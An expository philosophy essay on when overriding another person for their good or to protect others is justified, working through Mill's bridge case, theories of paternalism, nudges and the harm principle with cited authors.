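# Imposed benevolence: when overriding another agent's actions is justified

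## What it means to impose benevolence

Imposed benevolence means overriding what another agent has chosen to do, without that agent's consent, for the sake of some good. Parents do this to their children, doctors to their patients, and governments to the people they govern.

In the first case, a man is about to step onto a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe. There is no time to warn him, so the officer seizes him and turns him back. The case comes from *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill thought the officer does not really infringe the man's liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. In the second case, a man is beating his son, and a neighbour comes in and holds the father's arm.

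Imposing benevolence can mean two things. An agent can impose his own goodwill on the person he overrides, as the officer does when he acts for the good of the man he stops. Or he can impose decent conduct on a person who would otherwise treat others badly, as the neighbour does when he makes the father treat the boy much as a benevolent father would. The neighbour acts for the boy and may not wish the father well at all. Philosophers call the first kind paternalism, which is interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without consent, for that person's own good. The usual defence of the second is the harm principle, the rule in Mill's *On Liberty* that only the prevention of harm to others can justify compelling anyone.

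A neighbour who holds a father's arm to stop him hitting his son changes what the father does, but doesn't make him kind. Immanuel Kant held that nobody can perfect another person, because a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends by his own idea of duty, as Baron and Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*.

These cases involve three roles. The overrider steps in, the overridden agent is the person whose action the overrider stops, and an affected party is anyone the action would have helped or harmed. In the second case, the neighbour, the father and the boy take one role each. On the bridge, the walker takes two, because he is both the man the officer stops and the man who would have drowned. The third role needs its own name because people easily overlook it. A father may say that how he treats his son is his own business, and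 Mill complained that public opinion half agreed, as if a man's children were literally a part of himself. Mill answered that a person should be free in his own concerns but has no such freedom when he acts for someone else. The father may also say that he beats the boy for the boy's good. If he believes it, he and the neighbour both claim to be acting for the boy, and someone has to decide between them.

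### Benevolence and beneficence

Someone can wish people well without helping them, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* defines benevolence as a character trait, the disposition to act for the benefit of others, and beneficence as the acts and rules that aim at that benefit. Lisa Rivera's *Harmful Beneficence* (2011) likewise defines a beneficent act by its intention. Because both define beneficence by its aim, they leave no word for help that works, which anyone judging an override needs. Here, benevolence means wishing others well for their own sake, and beneficence means actually doing them good.

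Rivera's example of a car mechanic shows the difference this makes. A mechanic who repairs a customer's clutch only because it is her job is not beneficent by Rivera's definition, but she is by the stricter one, because the customer is better off whether or not she cares about that. If she then fixes a headlight for free because she has noticed that the customer emptied his bank account to pay for the clutch, she is also benevolent.

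Rivera's example of benevolence that goes wrong comes from a 1995 film about Albert Schweitzer, the Alsatian doctor who worked in Gabon. She does not claim that the film is accurate. In the film, Schweitzer cares about his patients, gives up a great deal for them and treats thousands. He also gives a dying chief, Mata, a placebo instead of telling him the truth. Mata is less afraid for a while, but he loses the chance to prepare properly for his funeral ceremony. Whether this did him good on balance depends on what the ceremony meant to him, and Schweitzer was in a poor position to know because he had never tried to learn the local language.

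Most of the damage in the film involves no override. Some Gabonese welcomed the European goods Schweitzer supplied and stopped taking part in the arrangements by which neighbours helped one another farm. When the colonial period ended and they had to live by farming again, their neighbours no longer trusted them and refused to cooperate. Schweitzer's benevolence harmed these people even though they had accepted everything he gave them, so benevolence is unlikely to be more reliable when the recipient refuses it.

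### What overriding is, and what it is not

To override an agent is to prevent, replace or reverse what the agent has chosen to do, without that agent's consent. The officer at the bridge prevents an action, a nurse who puts sweetener in a diabetic patient's tea when the patient asked for sugar replaces a choice, and a son who cancels the car his elderly father ordered yesterday reverses one. An agent can be overridden without protesting. The patient may never notice the sweetener, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* points out, a person who is unaware of what someone is doing to him has neither consented nor refused. But if the patient asked the nurse last week to make the switch, the nurse has her consent and is not overriding her.

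Advice and persuasion fall outside the definition. Mill thought that a person's own good can justify reasoning or pleading with him, but not compelling him. An officer who shouts "the bridge is rotten" to a man about to cross has given advice, and if the man turns back, he has changed his own mind. Refusing to help also falls outside the definition. Baron and Fahmy note that, on Kant's view, we may decline to give people things they think will make them happy, as long as they have no right to those things. They remain free to get them elsewhere.

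An incentive makes an option more or less attractive but leaves it open. The line between an incentive and an override is less clear than this suggests. Mill held that a tax on alcohol whose sole purpose is to make it harder to get differs from a ban only in degree, since the higher price is a ban for anyone who cannot pay it. So the same tax can be an incentive for a rich drinker and very close to an override for a poor one.

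Threats are harder still to classify. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. The officer uses force, which plainly overrides the walker's action. But most philosophers since Robert Nozick's 1969 work have thought of coercion as using threats to put pressure on another agent's will, as Anderson (2010) observes in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*. The officer bypasses the walker's will without putting pressure on it, whereas someone who gives in to a threat has still, in a minimal sense, chosen. It seems best to count a threat as an override only when it leaves the person no alternative he could reasonably be expected to take.

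Punishment comes too late to override the act it punishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, a state can enforce its law by direct force or by punishing those who break it. Only direct force stops the beating while it is going on. Fining the father next month doesn't undo the beating, whereas making a thief return what he took reverses part of what he did. The prospect of a fine might have deterred the father beforehand, but then it would have worked as a threat.

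Some cases are borderline. Suppose a wife hides her sleeping pills because she fears that her husband may use them to kill himself. Philosophers disagree about whether she limits his liberty, and by the definition above she overrides him only if he has already decided to take them. Many nudges are also borderline. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level makes students more likely to take it, but she doesn't decide for them, and they probably hadn't yet made a decision that she could override.

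### What is good for a person

The officer and the neighbour both claim to benefit somebody, and any such claim relies on a view of what is good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three main views. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires.

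Each view faces objections. Many people would refuse to spend their lives attached to a machine that gave them any experience they liked, which suggests that they care about more than experience. A teenager who holds a gun to his head to spite his mother wants to pull the trigger at that moment, but he would plainly be better off putting it down. Critics call objective lists elitist because they imply that a thing can be good for someone who neither enjoys it nor wants it.

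In the bridge case the choice of theory makes no difference, because on all three views the man is normally better off not falling into the water. The choice matters a great deal in another stock example, the orphan monk. He has lived in a monastery since he was very young. He could leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. Suppose the abbot is sure the monk would do better outside and makes him leave. A hedonist will ask whether the monk is happier outside. An objective list theorist will ask what he has gained in friendship or knowledge, and may count the loss of his own choice against the abbot's decision, since autonomy can also be on the list.

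A desire theorist has more trouble, because the monk wanted to stay. The abbot might reply that the monk would have wanted to leave if he had known what the other lives were like. But even the informed version of the desire theory requires a person to actually have the desire, so giving him something he would want only if he knew more doesn't satisfy any desire of his. The abbot must either hope that the monk develops the desire later or admit that he is relying on a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

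Even a correct theory of well-being would not settle whether the abbot may act on it. A person can consistently hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and accept a strict rule against ever forcing it on them.

### Three questions, and a bridge that might hold

The abbot's case combines three questions that are easier to answer separately: what counts as imposed benevolence, how an observer could recognise it, and when it is justified.

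The first is a matter of definition, and the definition should leave morality out if possible, so that two people can agree that an override took place while disagreeing about whether it was right. This is not always possible, because whether a doctor who withholds information has interfered with her patient may depend on whether the patient had a right to be told, which is a moral question. Similarly, if "for good ends" meant ends that really are good, nobody could call an override benevolent without first approving of its aim. It is better to define good ends as those the overrider sincerely believes are good.

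But an observer cannot see beliefs. Someone on the riverbank who knows nothing about the bridge sees one man grab another, and a robbery would look the same for the first few seconds.

On the third question, Mill supplies a case in which an override is sincerely benevolent and still wrong. Mill held that if the bridge might collapse but is not certain to, only the walker can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. Suppose the walker hears the warning and decides to cross, but a passer-by drags him back out of concern. The passer-by is benevolent, and also beneficent if the bridge would have collapsed, but on Mill's view he had no right to drag the walker back.

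Some philosophers would not follow Mill at every level of risk, because they weigh the benefit to the person against his interest in deciding for himself. On that view, a nine in ten chance of collapse might well justify the passer-by in stopping the walker, but a one in a thousand chance would not, or else nobody could be allowed to climb a mountain. The passer-by may be just as worried about the walker in both cases, so his worry cannot explain the difference.

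### What a standard has to state

A standard for overriding is a rule that settles such cases before they arise. To do that it has to state five things:

1. *The trigger*: what must be happening, or about to happen, before anyone may step in.
2. *The evidence*: what the overrider must know, and how surely.
3. *The means*: what the overrider may do, and what he must try first.
4. *Who decides*: which person or body may judge that the first three conditions hold.
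5. *Who reviews*: who examines the override afterwards, and what that person can undo or punish.

Mill's remarks on the unsafe bridge cover four of the five. The trigger is that someone is about to suffer a harm he does not want. The evidence is that somebody has ascertained that the bridge is unsafe. The means are seizing him and turning him back, but only if there is no time to warn him. Mill allows a public officer "or any one else" to decide. He names no reviewer, but that omission may be excusable because the intervention is brief and the man can complain immediately.

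Mill's scheme for compulsory education goes further. It is imposed benevolence in the second sense, because it overrides fathers for the sake of their children. The state decides when to intervene, based on a public examination that shows whether a child who has reached a set age can read. If the child cannot, the father faces a moderate fine, which he may have to work off, and the child is sent to school at his expense. To prevent officials from using the compulsory examinations to shape opinions, Mill limits them to facts, positive science, and tools such as languages. The father may plead a sufficient excuse, though Mill does not say who hears the plea.

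Modern writers on paternalism have concentrated on the first three items. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on beneficence, virtually no one thinks that paternalism can be justified unless four conditions hold. The person must be at risk of a substantial and preventable harm, or of losing a benefit. The action must be very likely to prevent that harm or loss. Its expected benefits must outweigh its risks. And it must be the effective option that least restricts the person's autonomy. These conditions cover trigger, evidence and means, but not who applies them or who checks. Two people could accept all four and still disagree about whether the abbot may put the monk out on his own authority. Mill had a reason to worry about who holds such power. He thought that the power to prevent wrongdoing is far easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because an official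 could truthfully describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some offence easier to commit.

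## Overriding people for their own good

In an example from Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, Fatima loves loud concerts and refuses to wear earplugs, even though her doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing altogether within a year. She plans to drive to a concert tonight, so her friend Rob, who is worried about her hearing, hides her car keys. Nearly everyone would call this paternalism, but it is harder to say exactly what makes it so.

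### Three conditions, each with a hard case

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, offers a definition that many later writers start from. X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing something, or by leaving it undone, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does it without Y's consent.
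3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, keep it from falling, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Rob meets all three conditions. But suppose he had hidden his own keys instead. Fatima can only get to the concert in Rob's car, and he knows she will take it with or without his permission. She has no right to his car, so it is unclear what liberty she loses. The same question arises for the wife who hides her own sleeping pills from her husband. Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest of the three and leaves open whether she meets it.

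One solution is to define a paternalist as someone who intrudes on what another person is entitled to control. On Seana Shiffrin's similar definition, which Groll quotes, a paternalist puts his own judgment or action in place of another person's, in matters that concern her interests or legitimately lie within her control, because he thinks his own is better. He need not be aiming at her good. But appealing to entitlement brings a moral question back into the definition. It seems better to let "interferes" cover any case in which one person stops another from doing what she was going to do. Rob then interferes with Fatima in both versions, whoever owns the keys.

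An act can meet the second condition, lack of consent, without going against the person's will. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Ernest, whose friend Sabina is secretly paying off his debts. He would be very upset to find out, but it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so he has no will about it for her to act against. Groll thinks she is surely being paternalistic anyway. *Internal and External Paternalism* accordingly widens the condition to include acting with indifference to someone's values or desires. The case also shows that paternalism need not involve overriding anyone, because Ernest has made no choice for Sabina to override.

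The third condition is hard to apply to laws. Suppose some members of a legislature vote for compulsory motorcycle helmets to save riders from brain injuries, and others to save the public the cost of treating them. If paternalism requires acting *only* for the good of the person overridden, this law is not paternalistic, and hardly any law will be. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, requires instead that the restriction be "primarily" for the person's good, but a legislature's primary motive is hard to identify when its members have different ones. It is more practical to judge each reason separately, by asking, for example, whether protecting riders from themselves would justify the helmet law if nobody else paid anything for their injuries. Even if it would not, saving the public money may still justify the law.

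A paternalist can also override one person to protect another. If a government bans the manufacture of cigarettes for the sake of smokers, it overrides the manufacturer, who may not smoke. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism. He distinguishes it from ordinary cases of preventing harm to others, such as controlling a factory's smoke, because smokers who know the risk have agreed to it and people who breathe the factory's smoke have not. The cigarette ban therefore rests on the view that smokers' agreement should not count.

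### Four men at the bridge

Mill's officer is easy to defend because the man he pulls back from the unsafe bridge doesn't want to fall. Suppose four different men approach the same bridge.

The first man doesn't know the bridge he is about to cross is rotten. In Dworkin's version he speaks only Japanese, so shouting a warning won't help. A soft paternalist will hold him for as long as it takes to find out whether he knows about the danger. Pope regards soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial because it restricts only conduct that is not substantially voluntary.

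The second man knows that the bridge will collapse and wants to die. Once a soft paternalist has established this, the officer must let the man go. A hard paternalist thinks the officer may at least sometimes keep holding him. Dworkin describes a position in between, in which people who know they are liable to depression might all agree in advance to short interventions to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and, if so, try to treat him. On that basis, the officer could hold the man for some days but would eventually have to let him go.

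The third man is drunk. He has been told about the bridge and finds it funny, but he is in no state to weigh the information. The soft paternalist may therefore keep him off the bridge until he is sober, then let him decide. This is difficult for the officer because drunkenness comes in degrees, but he must either hold the man or release him.

The fourth man is sober and knows that the bridge will collapse, but believes that he will float gently down to the water. Dworkin uses this example, with a man at a window, to explain weak paternalism, which allows people to correct someone's means but not his ends. The man wants to come down safely and has chosen a way that will kill him, so a weak paternalist may stop him. If he is going out on the bridge because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, any mistake he is making is about values, and only a strong paternalist may stop him. Similarly,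 a weak paternalist can force a driver who prefers safety to convenience to wear a seatbelt, but only a strong one can force a helmet on a motorcyclist who really would rather feel the wind in her hair.

The two distinctions cut across each other. Soft and hard paternalists disagree about whether they may override an informed and voluntary decision, while weak and strong paternalists disagree about whether they may correct a person's ends. A soft paternalist would also stop the man who expects to float, because he isn't informed, and would explain gravity to him. If he listens politely and still expects to float, the soft paternalist has to decide whether someone with so stubborn a delusion can choose voluntarily. The weak paternalist doesn't have to settle that. He only has to know that the man wants to live. (Pope and some others use "strong" to mean hard and "weak" to mean soft, so a reader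 has to check which distinction a writer has in mind.)

### Do people know their own good best?

Almost nobody objects to stopping the first man, so the arguments against paternalism matter most for hard paternalism. Dworkin points out that the burden of proof could fall on either side, since a paternalist interferes with someone's liberty but is also trying to do her good. Most writers have followed Mill, who placed the burden on the person overriding an adult of sound mind, but on the person objecting when a child is overridden.

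The most familiar argument against overriding someone for her own good assumes that doing so makes sense only if it leaves her better off. She knows her tastes, plans and circumstances better than any outsider, so an outsider who overrides her will usually do more harm than good. There will be exceptions, but he can't identify them in advance, so he will do best never to override her. The argument fails without this claim about exceptions. As Dworkin observes, if we could describe them, we could write them into our rule and be paternalists in only those cases.

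Sarah Conly (2013), in *Why Paternalism Is Justified*, thinks the government should make some choices impossible or at least very difficult, because people can be bad at getting what they want. She relies on work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky, Richard Thaler, Cass Sunstein and others on the mistakes people regularly make when they assess information and choose means to their ends. According to the Future of Freedom Foundation's review of her book, these mistakes include looking for evidence that confirms what they already think, discounting the future too steeply and underestimating their risks. As a result, people smoke, run up credit-card debts and save too little for retirement. Conly thinks more information and gentle encouragement generally don't cure these failings. She would leave people's goals alone. Sunstein, in a review excerpted in First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*, reports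 that she would decide each case on its costs and benefits.

If people keep making the same mistakes, their mistakes are predictable, which is a good answer to the claim that nobody can pick out the exceptions. It is less clear that legislators should correct these mistakes, because they have the same biases. Legislators do have some advantages over a smoker, since they can commission studies and don't make the decision while craving a cigarette. But they can't know how much smoking matters to each person, such as an old man for whom it is one of the few pleasures left.

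Someone's good may also include running her own life. Mill thought that a man's own way of laying out his existence is best because it is his own. If so, every override deprives the person of something good, even when it works. Conly can weigh that loss against the benefits, but psychological evidence about bias can't show how large the loss is.

### Is paternalism an insult?

A smoker might accept all of Conly's evidence and still resent the ban. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, builds on attempts by Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong to explain why. Cholbi argues that someone who overrides a competent adult for her own good must believe his judgment about the matter is better than hers, since otherwise he would have no reason to replace hers with his. When he acts on that belief, he treats her as less than his equal in running a life, and competent adults have a claim to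 be treated as equals in this respect. He therefore wrongs her even if he was right and she ends up better off.

Quong would weaken the first premise. A man who hides his wife's cigarettes may think only that she lacks willpower, and he may have no more of it himself. For Quong, it is enough that he considers her ability poor.

Conly again gives the best reply. In *Against Autonomy*, she points out that the weaknesses she describes are common to all people and don't mark out any group as inferior. A legislator who votes for a seatbelt law has to wear a seatbelt too. She isn't looking down on other drivers, because she thinks she would make the same mistake. This seems right about general laws, but it doesn't help Rob much, since he has singled out Fatima and put no restriction on himself.

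Rob might say instead that his opinion of Fatima is true. He has watched her ignore her doctors, and it is hard to see how believing what the evidence supports insults her. Cholbi answers that respect requires us to defer to a rational agent even when she reasons badly. That may be so, but it leaves open how much we should defer, and Cholbi himself thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. The wrong also varies. A woman who tries to make her friend more frugal by insisting that he give her no birthday present interferes with his will less than if she disabled the pop-up adverts that tempt him to spend. Cholbi thinks the wrong is greater when the paternalist takes over a power more central to the other person's identity, which is why he finds strong paternalism generally worse than weak.

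The argument has lost some support. Groll defended a version of it in 2012, but by 2018 criticisms by Peter de Marneffe and David Enoch had more or less convinced him. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making and Expressive Respect* also challenges it, arguing that deciding on behalf of someone with a severe lifelong cognitive disability often expresses more respect for her. That doesn't apply to a competent adult like Fatima, but it suggests that deciding for someone is not insulting in itself.

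### Does a person's will settle the matter?

Groll's 2012 paper also contains an argument that doesn't depend on insults. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. He understands what the operation involves, thinks it isn't worth the risk, and refuses. His doctor takes his refusal very seriously, weighs it against the benefits, and operates anyway. This is a standard case of paternalism. But suppose the doctor instead decides that the distress of an unwanted operation would do Bob more harm than the tube would do him good, so she doesn't operate. She has done what Bob wanted because he wanted it, but Groll thinks she has still failed to respect him.

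Groll argues that a competent patient has authority over what others do to him for his own good, and that someone with authority can issue something like an order. An order is supposed to exclude other considerations rather than be weighed against them, so the doctor should not ask whether obeying Bob is good for Bob. Groll contrasts this with believing an expert. If we know an expert's claim is false, the fact that she made it gives us no reason to believe it, but it makes sense to obey a demand even when we know that doing so will do no good.

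Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly. He is confused about where he is, holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and has never been competent to make such decisions. Somebody else has to decide for him and should weigh his refusal, because forcing treatment on him may hurt him more than it helps. His refusal might even outweigh everything else. In Groll's terms, Carl's will would then be "substantially decisive", because it would settle the decision by being a large part of what is good for him. Bob's will is "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the decision without anyone weighing what is good for him.

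In his 2018 chapter, Groll turns this into a right. Competent adults have the exclusive right to act solely or overridingly for their own good, so anyone else needs their authorisation. Rob therefore wrongs Fatima even when the keys he hides are his own. Groll argues that this doesn't make most surprise parties wrong, because people have usually authorised such things implicitly, and couples give each other a good deal of leeway to look after one another. He admits that this sounds convenient, but replies that the details matter, and that a surprise party for someone known to hate them is a bit objectionable.

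A patient who is only just competent may refuse a treatment that would save his life, and nobody may weigh anything against his refusal. If he were very slightly more confused, his doctors could weigh his refusal against his survival. Competence comes in degrees, and it is odd that such a small difference in it should matter so much. A person's will is also not always obvious. Grill notes in *Respect for what?* that someone may choose one thing while preferring another, and would prefer a third if she lost some false beliefs.

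Another reply is that we sometimes override a person's will now to protect it later. Mill would not let anyone sell himself into slavery, and Dworkin takes Mill's reason to be that the seller would use his freedom to give it up. The same reasoning would allow a ban on drugs that destroy the mind. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who wrote *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, rejected this reasoning. He held that a person's future options, like his health, are part of his good, so overriding him to protect those options violates his sovereignty as much as overriding him to protect his health.

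Feinberg later softened this position. In the third volume of that work, *Harm to Self* (1986), he treated a person's sovereignty over himself as all or nothing, so that no interference with it could count as trivial. In the fourth, two years later, he conceded that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though rarely enough to prevail. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, takes this to mean that the absolute position had become too implausible to keep. Groll doesn't claim that the right he describes is absolute either. He argues that hard paternalism always wrongs the person, but allows that it may sometimes be the right thing to do. Anyone who agrees with him needs a standard for deciding when it is justified.

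### Three standards and one concert

Under Feinberg's test in *Harm to Self*, if a person isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to inform her or point out flaws in her reasoning. If she then makes a voluntary choice, they must respect it, however foolish. Suppose Rob suspects that Fatima never understood what her doctors told her. He may keep her keys long enough to go through it with her. If she understands and still wants to go without earplugs, he must return her keys.

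The test is only as clear as the word "voluntary". Pope accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. If we decide that someone who is young, impatient or very fond of something can't be choosing voluntarily, we can override almost anybody and call it soft paternalism.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, a paper about when AI systems really benefit people, adapt an example that Goldman published in 1980. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that he says goodbye and jumps onto the downtown one. The other steps in after him, grabs his hand and drags him off. He is annoyed until she points out which train it was. London and Heidari hold that she may do this on four conditions:

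- She knows what he would choose if he made a well-informed, considered choice by his own goals and values.
- He is ignorant of some fact that would lead him to choose it.
- In the circumstances, she can't tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
- The burdens she puts on him don't outweigh the risks of his missing what he would have chosen.

She would violate the last condition if she injured him or stopped the whole train. London and Heidari expect few cases to meet all four conditions.

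Rob's case doesn't meet these conditions, because Fatima already knows about the danger to her ears, and he could tell her anything she didn't know. It would be different if Rob had just heard that a fault in the sound system would make tonight's concert far louder than usual, and Fatima had left her phone at home and was about to drive off. Rob might then be justified in hiding the keys, if he knew her well enough to be sure the news would change her mind. The first condition is demanding. Mill's officer knows only that hardly anyone wants to fall into a river, so he would have to treat that as good enough evidence of what the man on the bridge wants.

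Neither of these standards would let Rob override Fatima once she is informed and has made up her mind. Pope's would, in principle. Pope argues that a hard paternalistic restriction is justified if and only if it meets seven conditions:

1. There is "strong evidence" that it meets each of the other six.
2. Its objective is to protect the person from "significant harm".
3. Her autonomy interest in the conduct is either low, or high but irrational (though still substantially autonomous).
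4. No morally preferable alternative that restricts autonomy less, such as soft paternalism, is available.
5. It has a high probability of success.
6. The harm it protects her from outweighs any harm it causes.
7. It is no more restrictive than necessary.

Hearing loss is a significant harm, and the warnings from Fatima's doctors are reasonable evidence that she risks it. But Rob's justification is otherwise weak. If he hides the keys, Fatima will miss one concert and probably go to the next, so he is unlikely to save her hearing. He also stops her from hearing the band at all, when the only danger is hearing it without earplugs. Live music may matter a great deal to her, for good reasons, but her interest in leaving the earplugs out is probably much weaker.

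A city that required earplugs at very loud concerts would come closer to meeting Pope's conditions. The rule would apply at every such concert and would not restrict the music. If the evidence of damage were strong, warnings had failed, and people kept the earplugs in, the rule might meet all seven conditions. The standards disagree here, because an informed Fatima could go in without earplugs under Feinberg's test, and also under London and Heidari's conditions. Pope accepts such results, and agrees that his conditions would justify a ban on smoking cigarettes, which few people currently favour.

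He puts the demand for strong evidence first partly because people have so often used paternalism as a disguise. American states once barred women from practicing law because they were supposedly timid and delicate, and a 1908 Supreme Court case concerned a ten-hour limit on women's work in laundries that was based on their supposed lack of strength. In 2002, however, the Court allowed the oil company Chevron to refuse a refinery job to a man with a liver condition. It found that the company's concern for his health was not a sham, since medical tests indicated that the work would endanger him.

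Pope's list of conditions doesn't specify who should decide or who should review the decision. He knows this matters, because a legislature has to make general rules and knows much less about any one person than her doctor does. He says such questions can wait until we know when hard paternalism is justified. But the evidence his first condition requires has to convince somebody, and a friend, a doctor and a legislature would need very different amounts of it.

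### Nudges, and who judges that someone is better off

The city could also leave Fatima free to refuse. Ushers could give everybody a pair of earplugs at the door, and anyone who didn't want them would have to hand them back. This is a nudge, like a pension scheme that enrols employees automatically and lets them leave. Such schemes have increased saving, because people tend to stay with whatever they have. Thaler and Sunstein, who made nudging famous, call their view libertarian paternalism. Dworkin doubts that "paternalism" is the right word, since a warning label interferes with nobody's liberty, and suggests that "benevolence" would do just as well.

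Some critics object that many nudges work through people's irrationality. An employee who stays in the pension scheme out of inertia has done the sensible thing for no good reason, and the same inertia may cost him money next time. Others object that people don't notice what is influencing them. In one experiment, office workers paid for their coffee more often when a painting of a pair of eyes hung above the machine, and most of those the researchers asked either hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with paying.

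Secrecy may not be necessary, though. In a 2014 study of end-of-life care, a default choice worked just as well when the researchers told people about it and explained why it was there. People are also inconsistent about what they find manipulative. Fox and Tannenbaum (2015) found that respondents on the left mostly supported a nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed the same nudge when it served a conservative one, while respondents on the right did the reverse.

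Thaler and Sunstein's test is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level passes this test if the students would rather be healthy than eat more cake, but fails if she merely thinks they should. Because the test measures success by people's own ends, it rules out strong paternalism, but it still allows force. Conly, who also wants people to reach their own goals, could accept the test and still ban cigarettes.

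It is less clear *when* people are supposed to do the judging. At the door, Fatima thinks earplugs ruin the music. Ten years later, if she can still hear, she may be glad she kept them in, or she may have no idea they made any difference. Riccardo Rebonato's definition of libertarian paternalism avoids the question by referring to the choices a person would make under idealised conditions. But the ushers can't ask an idealised Fatima, so they have the same problem as the abbot who was sure the monk would want to leave if he knew more.

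## Overriding people to protect others

Fatima's refusal to wear earplugs endangers only her own hearing. Suppose she comes home from the concert and plays the same music until four in the morning, and the baby next door can't sleep. Her neighbours don't have to claim that turning the music down would be good for her, but they do have to explain why they may stop the music when they may not stop her from being rude to them on the stairs. People who live close together annoy one another all the time, and they can't use force every time it happens.

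### What counts as harm

Mill argues in *On Liberty* that nobody may use power over an adult against his will except to prevent harm to others. This is known as the harm principle, and he applies it to pressure from public opinion as well as to law. He excludes children from its protection and, notoriously, the societies he called barbarian.

On this view, harm is necessary to justify interference but not always enough. Taylor (2023) explains in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle* that the principle determines which actions are society's business, but a further argument is needed to show that society should act on them. Mill gives two reasons for holding back. The person may behave better when left to his own discretion, or trying to control him may cause worse evils than it prevents. For example, if Fatima's music wakes the baby once a year, a police visit will probably do more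 harm than the music.

Mill never defines harm, but *The Limits of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Feinberg's definition: a setback to someone's interests that results from wrongful acts or omissions by others. A tennis player who loses a final suffers a setback, and so does a shopkeeper whose rival sells a better product, but neither is harmed, because nobody has wronged them. If a friend carelessly forgets to drive Fatima to the airport and her plane crashes without her, he has wronged her but not harmed her, because she is better off for missing it.

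Feinberg's definition makes harm depend on what is in a person's interests, and theories of well-being disagree about that. If moral goodness is itself one of the things that are good for people, then anyone who corrupts a friend has harmed him, and the criminal law again includes many of the moral judgments Feinberg wanted to keep out of it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz instead defined harming someone as diminishing his prospects, but a slap rarely does that and still seems to be a harm. Feinberg's definition is better for most purposes, because all plausible theories of well-being agree that the baby has an interest in sleeping.

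### Unkindness and offence

Mill thinks a man whose bad habits grieve his family deserves reproach for his unkindness. If the same habits leave him unable to support his children, society may also punish him, but only for failing the children. He would be just as guilty if he had put their money into a prudent investment. Similarly, nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. A case leaves "the province of liberty", in Mill's phrase, when there is definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to somebody else.

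So the harm principle leaves people free to be cold. Fatima's neighbours may avoid her and tell their friends why, but they can't force her to be friendly. Hurt feelings can still count. A father who never hits his son but tells him every day that he is worthless sets back the boy's interests badly and wrongs him, which is harm by Feinberg's definition. Unkindness that breaches no duty or does no lasting damage does not count as harm, but this kind of unkindness may be less common within a family than the father thinks.

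Offence is harder to exclude from the definition of harm, because people who are disgusted do suffer. Mill imagines a country where most people are Muslims and find the eating of pork revolting. If their disgust counted as harm, they would be justified in banning pork. Mill replies that a person's feeling for his own opinion counts for more than another's offence at his holding it, just as an owner's desire to keep his purse counts for more than a thief's desire to take it.

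Feinberg conceded that preventing serious offence to others is a good reason for a criminal prohibition, provided that the prohibition is probably necessary and would probably work. To keep this from justifying the pork ban, he also considered how easily people could avoid what offended them, and gave little weight to offence at merely knowing what others do in private. This seems a reasonable compromise, since passengers on a crowded bus can't avoid a man having sex there, but people can easily avoid watching a neighbour eat pork.

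### Immorality that harms nobody

Suppose some adults agree to fight to the death with swords, and other adults buy tickets. Nobody sees the fight unless they want to. Feinberg discussed contests of this kind, and the harm principle gives no ground for stopping them if the fighters' consent is genuine. Many people will think this counts against the principle.

Legal moralists would stop the fight because it is wrong. They hold that an act's immorality is a reason to prohibit it even if it harms nobody, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. Patrick Devlin, an English judge who defended the view in the 1960s, argued that a shared morality holds a society together as much as its government does, so a society may defend its morality as it defends itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a society needs some shared rules, such as those against violence and dishonesty,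 but that a change in its morality doesn't necessarily destroy it. Devlin offered no historical evidence of societies that had collapsed this way. The collapse of a social order, such as apartheid in South Africa, also isn't always bad.

Michael Moore has a better argument. He says we care about harm to people who have not consented to it because causing such harm breaches our moral obligations. Feinberg seems to agree, since he disregards harms that nobody wrongfully caused, such as the tennis player's. But if an act's harm matters because the act is wrong, it is puzzling that wrongness should count for nothing when there is no harm.

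Feinberg's defenders can reply that the wrong and the setback may both be necessary. The wrong is why we may override this person, and the setback determines whom we are protecting. When the police stop the swordfight, they can claim to protect only the fighters. That is paternalism, which needs its own defence. Hart was willing to defend it, and argued for a harm principle that covers harm to oneself. He accused Mill of carrying his protests against paternalism to fantastic lengths.

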